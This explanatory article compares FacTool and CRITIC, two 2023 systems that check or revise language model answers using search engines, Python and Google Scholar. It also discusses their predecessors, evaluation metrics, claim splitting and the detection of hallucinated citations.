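# FacTool and CRITIC: checking and correcting language model outputs with external tools

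## What the two systems do and the ideas they rest on

FacTool and CRITIC are frameworks from 2023 for checking the output of a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT. These models write fluently whether or not the content is true, and researchers call the plausible falsehoods hallucinations. Both frameworks let a model consult an external tool, such as a search engine or an interpreter that runs Python code, which takes a text query and returns a result. FacTool uses the result to detect and label errors, while CRITIC uses it to replace the erroneous text.

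Suppose someone asks a model about Argentina's football record, and it answers that Argentina beat West Germany in the 1986 final and has not won the World Cup since. The first part is true, but the second has been false since Argentina won in 2022. *FACTOOL* (Chern, Chern and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that would split this response into claims, which are single checkable statements, and return a verdict on each one. It would mark the claim about the 1986 final true and "Argentina has not won the World Cup since 1986" false. The false claim is one of the paper's test cases. The evidence, which is whatever the tool returns and the model then uses, included snippets about the 2022 title alongside older ones that counted only two championships, and FacTool running on GPT-4 judged the claim false.

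*CRITIC* (Gou, Shao and colleagues, 2023) works on the whole response. The system would search, write a critique (an explanation of what is wrong, here that Argentina won again in 2022) and give it to the model, which then writes a new answer. The user gets a different text, rather than the original with one statement marked as in FacTool, and has to trust that the rewriting improved it.

The two systems overlap slightly, because FacTool also prompts the model to correct any factual claim it rejects. But FacTool never puts the correction into the response, and the experiments evaluate only the labels.

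### Why a model's own judgement was not enough

The simplest alternative is a self-check, in which the model judges its own output without any tool. Gou and colleagues tested this with the early 2023 version of ChatGPT on three sets of general-knowledge questions. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, the model judged its own answers correctly 54.0% of the time. Only 40.9% of those answers were right, so rejecting every answer would have scored 59.1%. On TriviaQA, where most answers were right, the self-check scored 83.8%, below the 86.4% from accepting every answer. On AmbigNQ, it scored 62.5%, above the 53.2% from accepting every answer. Gou and colleagues concluded that models cannot reliably judge their own knowledge. This seems unsurprising if a model can judge a mistake only with the same memory that produced it.

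A search engine can supply facts newer than the model's memory. When Gou and colleagues asked who runs the Hertfordshire fire service, the model answered Darryl Keen, who had left the post in July 2021; the search found his successor, Alex Woodman. An interpreter supplies exact arithmetic. Chern and colleagues report a response that gave 23 × 4,319,216 as 99,305,768; one line of Python gives the correct product, 99,341,968. Google Scholar, an index of academic papers, supplies author lists that do not depend on the model's memory. Pan, Saxon and colleagues (2023) write in their survey, *Automatically Correcting Large Language Models*, that an outside source helps most with errors the model might not recognise by itself.

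The checks are only partly independent of language models, though. In both systems a model usually writes the query, and for factual questions a model also interprets the result. When FacTool checks code, even the expected outputs come from programs that the model wrote.

### Where the two came from

Automated fact-checking predates chatbots. Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018), in *FEVER*, published 185,445 short claims that annotators wrote by extracting facts from Wikipedia and altering many of them. For each claim, a system had to find the evidence in Wikipedia itself and label the claim supported, refuted or "not enough info". (Chern and colleagues write in passing that FEVER also supplies the evidence, but their own comparison table and the FEVER paper contradict this.) The best system Thorne and colleagues built labelled 50.91% of claims correctly, compared with about 33% for guessing.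 When it also had to produce the correct evidence, it scored 31.87%.

Thorne and colleagues' pipeline retrieved documents, selected sentences from them and compared these with the claim. FacTool handles factual questions in much the same way, but it drops their third label, "not enough info", and has to label each claim true or false. Thorne and colleagues were strict about the third label. They told annotators to use it when a sentence calls Shakira a Colombian singer and the claim is "Shakira is Canadian", because a person may hold two citizenships and the sentence therefore does not refute the claim.

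FEVER also supplied the claims to be checked, which averaged 9.4 tokens (words or pieces of words). A chatbot's response is longer, and its claims aren't marked. *RARR* (Gao, Dai and colleagues, 2022) handled such passages by having a model write questions about the text, searching the web for each question, and editing the text wherever the evidence disagreed. In one demonstration from the prompt, a passage says that a sleeper's nose switches between nostrils about every 45 minutes. A search finds an article that gives 2 hours instead, and the edit changes only that figure.

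Gao and colleagues scored their system on attribution (how much of the revised text the evidence supports) and on preservation of the original, because an editor could get perfect attribution by pasting in a retrieved page. They mostly avoided the word "fact-checking" for their work because "attribution does not entail correctness". A text can agree with a source that is wrong. The same caution applies to FacTool, because Chern and colleagues define factuality as support by evidence under specific rules. A verdict of "true" means that the evidence FacTool found backs the claim.

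Two methods from March 2023 put the weight on revision. *Self-Refine* (2023) needs one model and three prompts, which ask it to write a draft, comment on the draft and revise it. No outside evidence enters. *Reflexion* (2023) often appears beside it as another case of self-feedback, and Pan and colleagues list it that way, but it starts from something external: a success or failure signal from the environment, which the model turns into written notes for its next attempt. Gou and colleagues object that both methods leaned on an oracle setting, an experiment in which the known right answers decide which outputs get revised. Nobody has those answers in real use. (Gou and colleagues report oracle figures too, but separately from their main ones.)

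CRITIC appeared in May 2023 and was published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2024, while FacTool appeared in July 2023. CRITIC is roughly Self-Refine's loop with tool results included in the comments, and FacTool is roughly FEVER's task, except that it must first find the claims to check. In August 2023, Pan and colleagues classified both as iterative methods that correct output after generation using feedback from external tools. This description fits CRITIC, but FacTool runs once and stops at a verdict without correcting the output.

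Recent papers still discuss or use the predecessors. *A Survey on Test-Time Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) presents Self-Refine as a way to improve answers without training, *Decomposing and Revising What Language Models Generate* (2025) uses RARR as a baseline, and *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026) builds Reflexion into agents for the home.

### The two designs side by side

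| | FacTool | CRITIC |
|---|---|---|
| Input | A prompt and a model's response to it | A prompt and the model's own first answer |
| Unit checked | One claim: a short factual statement, a block of code, an arithmetic step, or a citation (title, year, authors) | The whole answer, program or passage |
| Tools | Google Search, Python interpreter, Google Scholar | Google search with page text, Python interpreter, Perspective API (a service that scores text for toxicity) |
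| Rounds | One | Up to 3 for questions, up to 4 for programs and toxicity |
| Output | True or false for each claim and for the response | A revised answer |
| Tasks tested | Factual questions, code generation, maths problems, scientific literature reviews | Factual questions, maths problems solved by writing programs, toxicity reduction |
| Base models | ChatGPT (gpt-3.5-turbo), GPT-4 | text-davinci-003, ChatGPT (gpt-3.5-turbo), LLaMA-2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters |

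Both systems steer existing models with prompts, which are written instructions that often include a few worked examples. Neither involves further training, so both can run on a model whose inner workings are closed to the user. All the base models date from 2023 or earlier and are far behind current ones, so their absolute scores are outdated and the comparisons between conditions are more useful now.

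### The measures

In these papers, F1 can be a score for verdicts or a score for short answers, and the two scores can't be compared.

For verdicts, take ten claims, of which seven are true and three false. A checker labels six of them true, five rightly and one wrongly. Chern and colleagues treat true claims as the positive class. Precision is then the share of "true" labels that are correct, 5/6 or 83%, and recall is the share of true claims that received the label, 5/7 or 71%. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

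F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 77%.

The remaining two true claims, which the checker labelled false, are false alarms.

This convention rewards a checker for recognising true claims, although users mostly want to find the errors. A useless checker that labels all ten claims true has a precision of 70%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 82%, which beats the first checker. The order reverses if false claims are the positive class. The first checker flagged four claims, two of which were false, and missed one error, so its F1 is 57%, while the useless checker's is zero. For factual questions and literature reviews, Chern and colleagues judge whole responses more strictly, counting a response as factual only if every claim in it is.

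Short answers can be scored by exact match, which gives one point if the answer is identical to a reference answer and zero otherwise, or by word-overlap F1, which gives partial credit for shared words. *Machine Comprehension Using Match-LSTM and Answer Pointer* (2016) reports both, using the best-matching reference answer when there are several. Its test data came from *SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016), a collection of more than 100,000 questions whose answers are segments of a given passage.

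For the fire-service question, CRITIC's revised answer was "Alex Woodman (since September 2021), Darryl Keen (until July 2021)", and the reference answer was "Darryl Keen". Two of the revised answer's ten words match the reference, so precision is 0.2. Both reference words are present, so recall is 1. This gives an F1 of 0.33 and an exact match score of zero, even though CRITIC's answer was correct and the reference was out of date.

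A full score can also mislead. Another question was which screenwriter with credits for *Evolution* co-wrote a film starring Nicolas Cage and Téa Leoni. The model first answered David Diamond, then searched and changed its answer to David Weissman, which matched the reference and scored 1.00. But the snippets it retrieved credit both men with both films, so they support the first answer equally well.

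Measuring revision takes two more numbers, the repair rate (the share of wrong answers it corrects) and the damage rate (the share of right answers it makes wrong). Suppose six of ten answers are right at the start. If revision corrects two of the four wrong answers and makes one of the six right answers wrong, the repair rate is 50%, the damage rate is 17%, and the total number of right answers rises from six to seven. In an oracle setting, where only the wrong answers are revised, the same reviser would end with eight right answers.

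The last measure, AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), applies when a checker gives a confidence score instead of a yes or no. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Ties count as half, and guessing gives 0.5. If two right answers score 0.9 and 0.6 and two wrong ones score 0.7 and 0.2, the right answer scores higher in three of the four pairings, so AUROC is 0.75.

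AUROC needs no cut-off between "right" and "wrong", so it can look quite different from accuracy. The self-check that had 54.0% accuracy on HotpotQA had an AUROC of 0.713, so the model's confidence carried some information about its errors. Gou and colleagues also tested a cruder signal, again without tools, by sampling 20 answers to each question and counting how often the original answer came back. Its AUROC on HotpotQA was 0.831, the same as CRITIC's with a search engine. CRITIC was ahead on the other two question sets, by 0.810 to 0.760 on AmbigNQ and 0.818 to 0.745 on TriviaQA.

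## What gets checked and how evidence is searched for

A chatbot's response to a factual question may contain several claims, too many to check with a single search. FacTool and CRITIC both use a language model to decide which claims to look up and what to search for. In FacTool, the model lists the claims and writes all the queries before searching. CRITIC keeps the answer whole, and the model searches, reads the result and searches again.

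### FacTool's claims, queries and snippets

For factual questions, FacTool first prompts ChatGPT to list every claim in the response that a person could verify. Each claim must have fewer than 15 words and make sense by itself, so ChatGPT has to replace pronouns with the names they stand for.

Two worked examples in the prompt show the model how to split text into very fine-grained claims. In one, three sentences about the tennis player Tomas Berdych become seven claims. The first sentence, which reports that he won a match 6-1, 6-4 on Saturday, yields two claims, one with the day and one without.

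Suppose a response reads, "A digital artwork called 'Everydays: The First 5000 Days' is the most valuable NFT ever sold. It went for $69 million." (An NFT, or non-fungible token, is a tradable digital record of ownership.) Chern and colleagues print the queries and evidence for test cases corresponding to both statements. Extraction replaces "It" with the artwork's title so that the second claim can be looked up on its own. The first claim is 16 words long in the paper's wording, so ChatGPT evidently didn't always keep to the word limit.

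FacTool then uses a second prompt to have ChatGPT or GPT-4 write two "effective and skeptical" search queries per claim. The meaning of "skeptical" is clearer from the prompt's examples, such as the queries "Who is the CEO of twitter?" and "CEO Twitter" for the claim "The CEO of twitter is Bill Gates". Neither query names Bill Gates, so the search doesn't favour pages that mention him alongside Twitter.

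FacTool sends the queries to Google through Serper, a service that gives programs access to Google's results. It collects only the text that Google displays and doesn't open the pages. This text consists of the snippets under ordinary results, the answer boxes that sometimes appear above them, and entries from Google's knowledge graph, a database of structured facts about people and things. For the two claims about the artwork, FacTool collected the following.

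| Claim | Queries | Among the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| "Everydays" is the most valuable NFT ever sold | "Most valuable NFT ever sold"; "Everydays: The First 5000 Days" | A ranking with "Merge" first at $91.8 million and "Everydays" second at $69.3 million; entries for the work's artist, owner and medium |
| "Everydays" sold for $69 million | "Everydays: The First 5000 Days sale price"; "$69 million Everydays artwork" | A snippet with the price of $69.3 million at Christie's in 2021; a snippet with the round figure of $69 million |

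FacTool running on GPT-4 labelled both claims false. The ranking was enough to settle the first claim. The entries for owner and medium were not needed, and probably appeared because one of the queries was just the title. In the second row, the last query departs from the sceptical pattern because it contains the figure being checked.

The evidence for the second claim also included a snippet that calls "Everydays" the most expensive NFT ever, which contradicts the ranking found for the first. FacTool would not detect this contradiction even if both claims came from the same response, because it judges each claim only against the results of its own queries. Here the ranking happened to turn up for the first claim, where it mattered. If the two snippets had been swapped, FacTool would have retrieved the ranking but not used it to check that claim.

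A second query doesn't always add evidence. For the claim that the modern fortune cookie was invented in the United States, the model wrote one query about where fortune cookies were invented and another about their history in the United States. The evidence Chern and colleagues print for that claim is the same snippet repeated twice.

The number of searches grows with the number of claims. In the main experiment, the 50 responses to factual questions yielded 233 claims, or about 4.7 per response. At two queries per claim, an average response requires more than nine searches.

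### How good is the list of claims?

Every step after extraction depends on the list of extracted claims. Chern and colleagues tested extraction separately on RoSE, a dataset of text summaries that human annotators had already broken down into single facts. They had three models, including Flan-T5 XXL, an older open model from Google, extract claims from 100 summaries. They then measured how similar the extracted claims were to the annotators' 527 reference claims for those summaries.

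| Similarity to the reference claims (F1) | GPT-4 | ChatGPT | Flan-T5 XXL |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 (shared words) | 0.786 | 0.784 | 0.733 |
| ROUGE-2 (shared pairs of adjacent words) | 0.677 | 0.661 | 0.641 |
| ROUGE-L (longest shared word sequence, gaps allowed) | 0.767 | 0.766 | 0.724 |
| BERTScore (similarity of meaning, as another model represents it) | 0.718 | 0.717 | 0.541 |

GPT-4 and ChatGPT performed almost equally well, and Chern and colleagues chose ChatGPT because it was cheaper. They ruled out Flan-T5 partly because it could process only 512 tokens at a time, too few for the longer responses.

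These scores show that the models can imitate the annotators' style of splitting, although the two examples in the prompt came from the same dataset. They don't show that the claims preserve the meaning of the text. For example, changing "less" to "more" in the false claim "Jupiter is less dense than Saturn", another of FacTool's test cases, reverses its meaning. But the two versions share five of their six words, so their ROUGE-1 is 0.83, which is higher than GPT-4's average.

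The scores may not show completeness either. The paper's formula matches each extracted claim to the most similar reference claim and averages the similarity scores. Read literally, it doesn't penalise an extractor for reference claims it missed. If a summary had five reference claims and a model extracted only one of them, word for word, the score would be a perfect 1.0.

FacTool's main experiment has the same limitation. Its human annotators labelled only the claims that ChatGPT had extracted. If ChatGPT skipped a false statement, that statement was never tested, and a response with no other error counted as true. FacTool's scores on factual questions therefore measure how well it judges the claims it has found, with no penalty for those it overlooked.

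*Factcheck-Bench* (2023) compared how ChatGPT and human annotators split 277 sentences worth checking into claims, using a different prompt from FacTool's. The number of claims differed for 66 sentences, almost a quarter. ChatGPT produced more claims than the annotators for 48 of these and fewer for 18. Where the numbers agreed, the wording was close, with a word overlap of 0.88.

Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, proposed a more suitable test. It checks whether each claim follows from the source text, whether the claims together cover everything verifiable in it, and whether any context left out of a claim would change the verdict. Their extractor, Claimify, also looks for sentences that remain ambiguous even in context. Of the claims it extracted, 99% followed from the text. A high score on this test would mean more than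 a high ROUGE score, because a claim with its meaning reversed would fail the test.

### CRITIC's search

In CRITIC, Gou and colleagues have the model answer the question with step-by-step reasoning and then ask it, "What's the problem with the above answer?" The model writes its critique under two headings, plausibility and truthfulness, without using a list of claims.

In this prompt, "plausible" means little more than that the answer is the kind of thing the question asks for. If the question asks for a year, "1947" is plausible. This check can catch an empty or off-topic answer, but any year would pass, including a wrong one.

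CRITIC uses a search engine to check truthfulness. The worked examples in the prompt show the model how to search for the question, then for its proposed answer as a full sentence, and then for whatever is still unresolved. Each time the model writes a query, the program runs it and pastes the result underneath before the model continues, so the model has all the earlier results in its context when it writes the next query.

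In one of CRITIC's worked examples, the question is which car innovation Prince Henry of Prussia developed in 1911, and the proposed answer is the spark plug. The first search finds a page that credits him with a windshield wiper and, according to some sources, the car horn. The model then searches for when he invented those two things. FacTool would be unlikely to produce that second query, because its model writes queries from the claim alone, and the claim "Prince Henry developed the spark plug" mentions neither invention.

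The advantage is less clear in the case of the Hertfordshire fire chief. There the model first searched for the question, restricted to the county council's website, and found no name. A search for its own answer revealed that the man had retired, which prompted a third search for his successor. But the third query was simply "Hertfordshire fire and rescue service chief fire officer", much the same as the short keyword queries that FacTool writes in advance. Reading the earlier result gave the model a reason to continue, while the wording of the query owed nothing to it. (Whether adaptive search leads to better verdicts than a single search is a separate matter, which tests of FacTool's successors address.)

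When a model searches step by step, misreading an early result may lead it to use its remaining searches on the wrong thing. FacTool's fixed queries avoid this risk.

In CRITIC, Gou and colleagues limit the model to seven interactions. For each query, the program opens only the top page, finds the passage that approximately matches Google's snippet, and keeps no more than 400 characters. Seven extracts add up to about one page of text. FacTool uses only the snippets, but it collects them from several results at once, so a poor top result affects it less.

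They also stored every query and its result, about 9 gigabytes between January and April 2023, and reused them in later runs. Google's results change from day to day, so without the cache two versions of the method might have received different evidence. Reusing the results makes comparisons within the paper fairer, but it also means the scores depend on what Google returned in early 2023.

### The film question, step by step

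A critique can be only loosely tied to its evidence, as an example from CRITIC shows. The model had to name the screenwriter of *Evolution* and a film with Nicolas Cage and Téa Leoni. It reasoned that the film was *The Family Man* and that David Diamond wrote it. This answer passed the plausibility check because the question required a name and Diamond is a name. CRITIC then switched the answer to David Weissman.

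To check truthfulness, the model first searched for the exact question. The top result was the Wikipedia article on David Weissman, and the extract named Don Jakoby, Diamond and Weissman as the writers of *Evolution*. The model correctly concluded that Weissman had co-written a film starring Cage and Leoni, but the extract in Gou and colleagues' listing doesn't mention such a film.

The model then searched for "The Family Man was co-written by David Diamond" and found a page about Diamond and Weissman's writing partnership. It correctly concluded that both men wrote *The Family Man*. It now had enough evidence to support its first answer, but the critique ended with "The answer needs major revision", and the model changed the name.

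Gou and colleagues list this as a success in correcting untruthful facts, but it is hard to say which fact was untruthful, since each answer left out a co-writer. The program read only Google's top result, which was Weissman's page. If Diamond's page had ranked first, the model might well have kept its first answer.

FacTool would presumably have split the first answer into a claim about which film it was and a claim that Diamond wrote it. Both are true, so a correct answer would have survived. A checker that has to attach "false" to a particular statement can't easily condemn an answer in which every statement is true, whereas a free-form critique can. (The dataset would still have scored the surviving answer as wrong, because its key contains only Weissman.)

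### What splitting can lose

Extracting claims from a text can remove their context, which is the most obvious loss, and FacTool's prompt contains examples of this. In one, a text about the dating app Tinder states that the app displays only the last 34 photos. The example extracts two claims from this statement, one with the number and one reading "Tinder only displays the last photos". The second has no clear meaning, and it's not obvious what evidence could show it to be true or false.

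*TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) illustrates the difficulty of choosing how finely to split text into claims. Its example sentence says that France has, as of 2026, a population of 64.5 million excluding its overseas departments. RefChecker (2024) breaks text into triples of subject, relation and object, and one of its triples is just that France has a population of 64.5 million. A search could easily find a different figure that includes the overseas departments, and a checker might then reject a correct sentence. VeriScore (2024) keeps the sentence whole, which preserves the context but makes the entire claim false if one detail, such as the year, is wrong. The paper's own system, also called TriQua, keeps the basic triple, attaches the date and the exclusion as separate qualifiers, and reports which component is wrong.

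Different systems also split the same text into very different numbers of claims. Liu and colleagues ran RefChecker, VeriScore and TriQua on 200 long GPT-4 responses. RefChecker extracted 5,198 claims, or about 26 per response. VeriScore extracted 10,686. TriQua extracted 10,032, or 15,216 (about 76 per response) if each qualifier is counted separately.

The number of claims matters a great deal under a rule like FacTool's, which counts a whole response as false if any claim in it is false. If a response is entirely true, and the checker correctly accepts 95% of true claims and makes its mistakes independently, then a response split into 26 claims passes with a probability of 0.95 to the power of 26, or 26%. With 53 claims, VeriScore's average, the probability is 7%. The text and the checker are the same in both cases, and splitting the text into many claims causes most of the false alarms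 on whole responses.

A score based on the share of true claims has the opposite weakness, because trivial claims can inflate it. Nested claims like those in the Berdych example also distort it. If Berdych had lost the match, both versions of the claim would be false and one mistake would count twice, while a mistake about the day would count only once.

Some text shouldn't be extracted as a claim. *DecMetrics* (2025) warns that treating examples and hypotheticals as assertions can unfairly lower a model's score. FacTool's prompt restricts claims to what a person can verify, but the extracted claims still included "Fortune cookies are enjoyed by people all over the world", which Chern and colleagues themselves call ambiguous.

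Newer systems try to fit the size of each claim to the text. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) argues that fixed splitting rules work poorly when some passages contain many more facts than others. It counts FacTool among the systems that split text into claims before verifying them. *ElementCheck* (2026) chooses how finely to check each sentence based on its complexity. Its dataset contains 5,020 verified sentences from 380 model responses, an average of about 13 per response. CRITIC's seven searches would not cover that many, even at one search per sentence.

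An error can be in the inference rather than in any single claim, as in a maths example from Chern and colleagues. A customer buys 5,364,765 glasses at $5 each, but every second glass costs only 60% of the price. ChatGPT's solution multiplied the number of glasses by $5. FacTool extracts only the calculations from a maths solution, so it missed the mistake, which was choosing the wrong calculation. Factual text can have the same problem when two true statements are joined by a "therefore" that doesn't hold.

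Omissions are even harder to catch, because a response that recommends a medicine without mentioning that it is dangerous in pregnancy may contain no false claim. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) has a separate label for related cases, in which evidence supports a claim as worded but missing conditions or context defeat it. Its system can apply that label but doesn't solve the problem. CRITIC at least shows the model the question and answer together, so a critique could in principle point out a bad inference or a gap, although the film example shows that it could also point out one that doesn't exist.

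### What checking the whole answer can lose

Gou and colleagues tested CRITIC's search on questions whose answers are mostly names, dates or numbers. Splitting such answers into separate claims would add little, since one search for the question and another for the answer cover nearly everything in the answer.

CRITIC is less suited to longer text. It stops after seven searches, and the first two cover the question and the answer as wholes, whereas FacTool needed more than nine searches for an average response in its own test set. A bigger problem is that CRITIC keeps no record of which statements it has checked. If a long answer comes back unchanged, the user can't tell whether the model verified the last sentence or never got to it.

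A supported part of a claim can also hide an unsupported one. *CREDENCE* (2026) describes this problem for a claim with three parts. If the evidence strongly supports two of them, a model judging all three at once may overlook that the same evidence contradicts the third. Judging the parts separately solves this only if the two supported parts can't outweigh the contradicted one when the verdicts are combined. The paper is inconsistent about how to combine them. In one place a single refuted part is enough to refute the whole claim, but in another the majority of the part-verdicts decides, which would let the two supported parts outvote the third.

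### Does splitting improve the verdict?

There are reasons to expect both gains and losses from splitting claims, and Hu, Long and Wang (2025) note in *Decomposition Dilemmas* that experiments have found both. In *MiniCheck*, Tang, Laban and Durrett (2024) split claims into their component facts, usually two to four, and checked each fact against a supplied document. GPT-4's results barely changed, specialised checkers' results improved or worsened, and the cost rose two- to fourfold. Tang and colleagues advised against splitting claims until someone could show a clear benefit.

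Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, think the disagreement arises because the result depends on whether each part gets its own evidence and whether the verdicts on the parts are reliable. To test this, they collected 399 complex rumours posted on Twitter during five breaking news events, along with news articles published within two days of each event. A model split the rumours into 1,169 parts. Three doctoral students labelled each part true, false or unverified, and marked the sentences in the articles that justified the label.

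Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters, then classified each whole rumour as true or false, leaving out those that remained unverified. Akhter and colleagues varied the model's input and measured its performance by macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for true and false rumours.

| What the model saw | Macro F1 |
|---|---|
| The rumour with all its evidence, unsplit | 0.564 |
| The parts with correct labels, all the evidence repeated for each part | 0.587 |
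| The parts with correct labels, each with its own evidence | 0.627 |
| The parts without labels, all the evidence repeated for each part | 0.581 |
| The parts without labels, each with its own evidence | 0.549 |

Only the third row shows a statistically reliable improvement over the unsplit rumour. It is also the most artificial condition, because the model received the students' labels and the sentences they had picked by hand. Without the labels, the same evidence gave the lowest score in the table. Splitting didn't help on two other collections, where Akhter and colleagues had no labels for the parts and could only repeat the full evidence. The score fell from 0.755 to 0.688 on 1,181 claims from many subject areas, and it hardly changed on 163 claims about COVID-19.

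In real use, the labels have to come from a model. When Akhter and colleagues used Qwen's labels on a smaller test portion of the rumours, the score was 0.596 if each part had its own evidence and 0.434 if all the evidence was repeated for every part. FacTool is closer to the first arrangement because it searches separately for each claim. But its evidence is limited to what Google returns for two queries, and it can't abstain on a claim. Akhter and colleagues found that abstaining, by labelling a part unverified, harmed the final verdict less than a confident wrong label.

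Liu and colleagues tested short claims that came with their evidence. Their larger model reached an F1 of 86.2 when it judged each claim whole. Splitting the claims into parts first lowered this to 85.9 with TriQua, 83.6 with VeriScore and 81.1 with RefChecker. With a smaller model the gap was wider: 87.6 for whole claims and 83.5 for the best of the three splitting methods. Much of the loss was on claims that the evidence supported, because rejecting one part was enough to reject the whole claim. The false-alarm problem described above therefore occurs even with claims of about a sentence.

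Splitting claims can also distract models. In *Think Right, Not More* (2025), models performed worse at checking claims about numbers when they first broke the claims into yes-or-no questions, mainly because some of the questions concerned side issues and the models' reasoning drifted towards those.

This evidence gives little reason to split a short claim when a capable model already has the right document. That is only a weak objection to FacTool, because its task is different. Its users want to know which sentences of a response to distrust, and a single verdict on the whole response doesn't identify them. FacTool also has to search for its evidence, and "Most valuable NFT ever sold" is a much better query than the paragraph it came from. Liu and colleagues mention that splitting might help with search but don't test it, because their claims came with the evidence attached.

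## Checking by running code, calculating and looking up citations

FacTool checks programs, calculations and citations with more specialised tools than web search, as CRITIC does for maths problems and offensive text. These tools differ in how directly their output settles the question. Arithmetic is the most direct case, because the interpreter's result shows whether the calculation is right. Google Scholar is less direct, since a matching entry shows that a paper exists but a missing entry is much weaker evidence that it doesn't. Running a program is less direct still, because the checker also needs to know what the program should return, which FacTool gets from a model. CRITIC repairs programs without any expected result, so its feedback settles even less. A toxicity score is the least direct, because it is another model's estimate of something people disagree about.

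### Arithmetic

FacTool prompts ChatGPT to list each calculation in a maths solution, along with the result given for it. In one of the prompt's examples, a $45 shirt is reduced by 20%, which yields the claims 0.20 × 45 = 9 and 45 − 9 = 36. ChatGPT or GPT-4 then writes a short Python program for each claim that prints "True" if the two sides are equal and "False" otherwise. FacTool takes the printed word as its verdict on the claim, and marks the whole solution false if any claim is false.

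Chern and colleagues tested this on ChatGPT's solutions to 100 problems from GSM-Hard, a version of the school maths collection GSM8K with much larger numbers. The solutions contained 284 calculations, of which 38 were wrong. FacTool running on GPT-4 caught all 38 and rejected 5 correct ones, for an F1 of 98.97. (The counts here and below are derived from the paper's percentages.) GPT-4's self-check, which had worked examples to follow but no interpreter, missed 13 of the 38.

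For whole solutions, FacTool's F1 was only 80.36. Of the 100 solutions, 53 reached a wrong answer, and FacTool passed 20 of these. Since it had caught every wrong calculation, the calculations extracted from these 20 solutions must all have been done correctly, but they were the wrong ones for the problem. For example, the solution about the glasses gave a total of $26,823,825 instead of $21,459,061.

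GSM-Hard probably also makes FacTool look more effective than it would be on ordinary school problems. Its large numbers lead models to make arithmetic errors that they would rarely make with smaller numbers. On ordinary problems, a larger share of wrong solutions would contain only reasoning errors, which FacTool would miss.

In the glasses example, ChatGPT also extracted several calculations with variables, which the prompt rules out, including "2x + 16,094,295 = total cost". To check this one, GPT-4 set x to 5, worked out the sum itself and had Python confirm that the sum equalled its own answer. The interpreter printed "True", but the comparison didn't test anything in ChatGPT's solution.

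The Python code that GPT-4 writes also sets how far a solution's figure may differ from the computed result. One solution gave 60,444,034 / 12 as 5,037,002.83, which is correct to two decimal places, but the code allowed a difference of no more than a billionth, so FacTool labelled the calculation false. For another calculation, which involved dollar amounts, the code allowed a difference of up to a cent. With that tolerance, FacTool would have accepted the first calculation too. A fixed rule, such as comparing to as many decimal places as the solution gives, would avoid this kind of false alarm.

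### Citations

For literature reviews, ChatGPT extracts the title, year and authors of every paper mentioned. FacTool searches Google Scholar for the title and compares the citation with the first result, on the assumption that the paper will appear there if it exists. The title and year must match exactly, apart from capitalization. A model compares the authors and accepts them if every surname in the citation appears in Google Scholar's list, so a citation can leave some authors out. If the title, year or authors fail the check, FacTool labels the citation false.

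Chern and colleagues had ChatGPT write 100 responses that each needed at least one citation. Of the 186 citations it produced, 153 were false. FacTool running on GPT-4 flagged all 153, along with 3 of the 33 correct ones, for an F1 of 95.24. GPT-4's self-check scored 36.71, barely above the 30.1 that accepting every citation would have scored. Fewer than a quarter of the citations the self-check accepted were correct.

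In FacTool's experiments, the gap between using a tool and having the model check itself is widest for citations. This makes sense because an invented title will still sound right when the model rereads it, whereas a Google Scholar search shows whether the paper is listed.

Chern and colleagues describe two of the false alarms. A 2019 paper on MDMA-assisted therapy failed the title match, and they attribute such errors to abbreviations in one version of the title. For *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, GPT-4 rejected the author list even though ChatGPT had named all six authors correctly. Requiring an exact match on the year could also cause false alarms, since many papers appear as a preprint one year and in a journal the next.

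Most of the citations in this test were false, so the three false alarms understate how often FacTool's flags would be wrong in published papers, where nearly all references are real. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, examined 111 million references from four large collections of papers and estimated that in August 2025 about 0.39% of references on the preprint server arXiv were hallucinated. Suppose FacTool checked 1,000 references, of which four were false, and made errors at the same rate as in this test. It would flag the four false ones along with about 90 real ones. The false-alarm rate is rough because it comes from only 33 correct citations, but most of the flags would be wrong even at a much lower rate.

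Zhao and colleagues faced this problem when they searched for each title in two large databases and found no match for 4.9% of references. Many of these were not academic works, or the software had misread their titles. Removing the non-academic ones lowered the unmatched share to 2.33%, and extracting the titles again lowered it to 1.54%. They then looked up the rest in Google Scholar. They estimated the number of hallucinated citations from how far the unmatched rate had risen above its level before chatbots, rather than counting every unmatched reference as fabricated. This gave an estimate of 146,932 in the four collections in 2025.

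This works for estimating a total, but an editor has to decide about individual references. Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, tried five current tools on 104 references from three documents. They had checked the references by hand and found problems in 33, including wrong titles, mismatched authors and faulty identifiers.

| Tool | Problematic references caught (of 33) | Real references flagged (of 71) |
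|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

(This RefChecker is a citation tool, unrelated to the claim-splitting system of the same name.) For four of the five tools, about half of the flags were wrong, and for HalRef more than two thirds were. These results are worse than FacTool's from 2023, but the task was harder because the tools often had to read references out of PDF files, and some of the errors they had to find were small mistakes in the details of real papers. Badalova and Mayr blame faulty extraction and gaps in the databases, among other things, and recommend checking every flagged reference by hand.

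Several failed matches in the same paper are stronger evidence of hallucinated citations than one. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026) looked for hallucinated citations in papers from computational linguistics conferences and found 275 affected papers in 2025, up from 20 in 2024. Every paper with nine or more suspicious references contained hallucinated ones. When a paper had only a few suspicious references, the cause was often a misread title. Most affected papers contain only a few hallucinated citations, so they lack this stronger evidence.

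A graded result may reflect the evidence better than FacTool's true or false. *Hallucination Detector* (Neralla, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that retrieves the closest real papers, scores how well the citation's title, authors and venue match, and rates each citation as trustworthy, partially supported or likely fabricated. It flagged the great majority of the confirmed fabrications it was tested on, which came from papers at a 2025 machine-learning conference. That test can't measure false alarms, the main weakness of the tools in the table, because every citation in it was fabricated.

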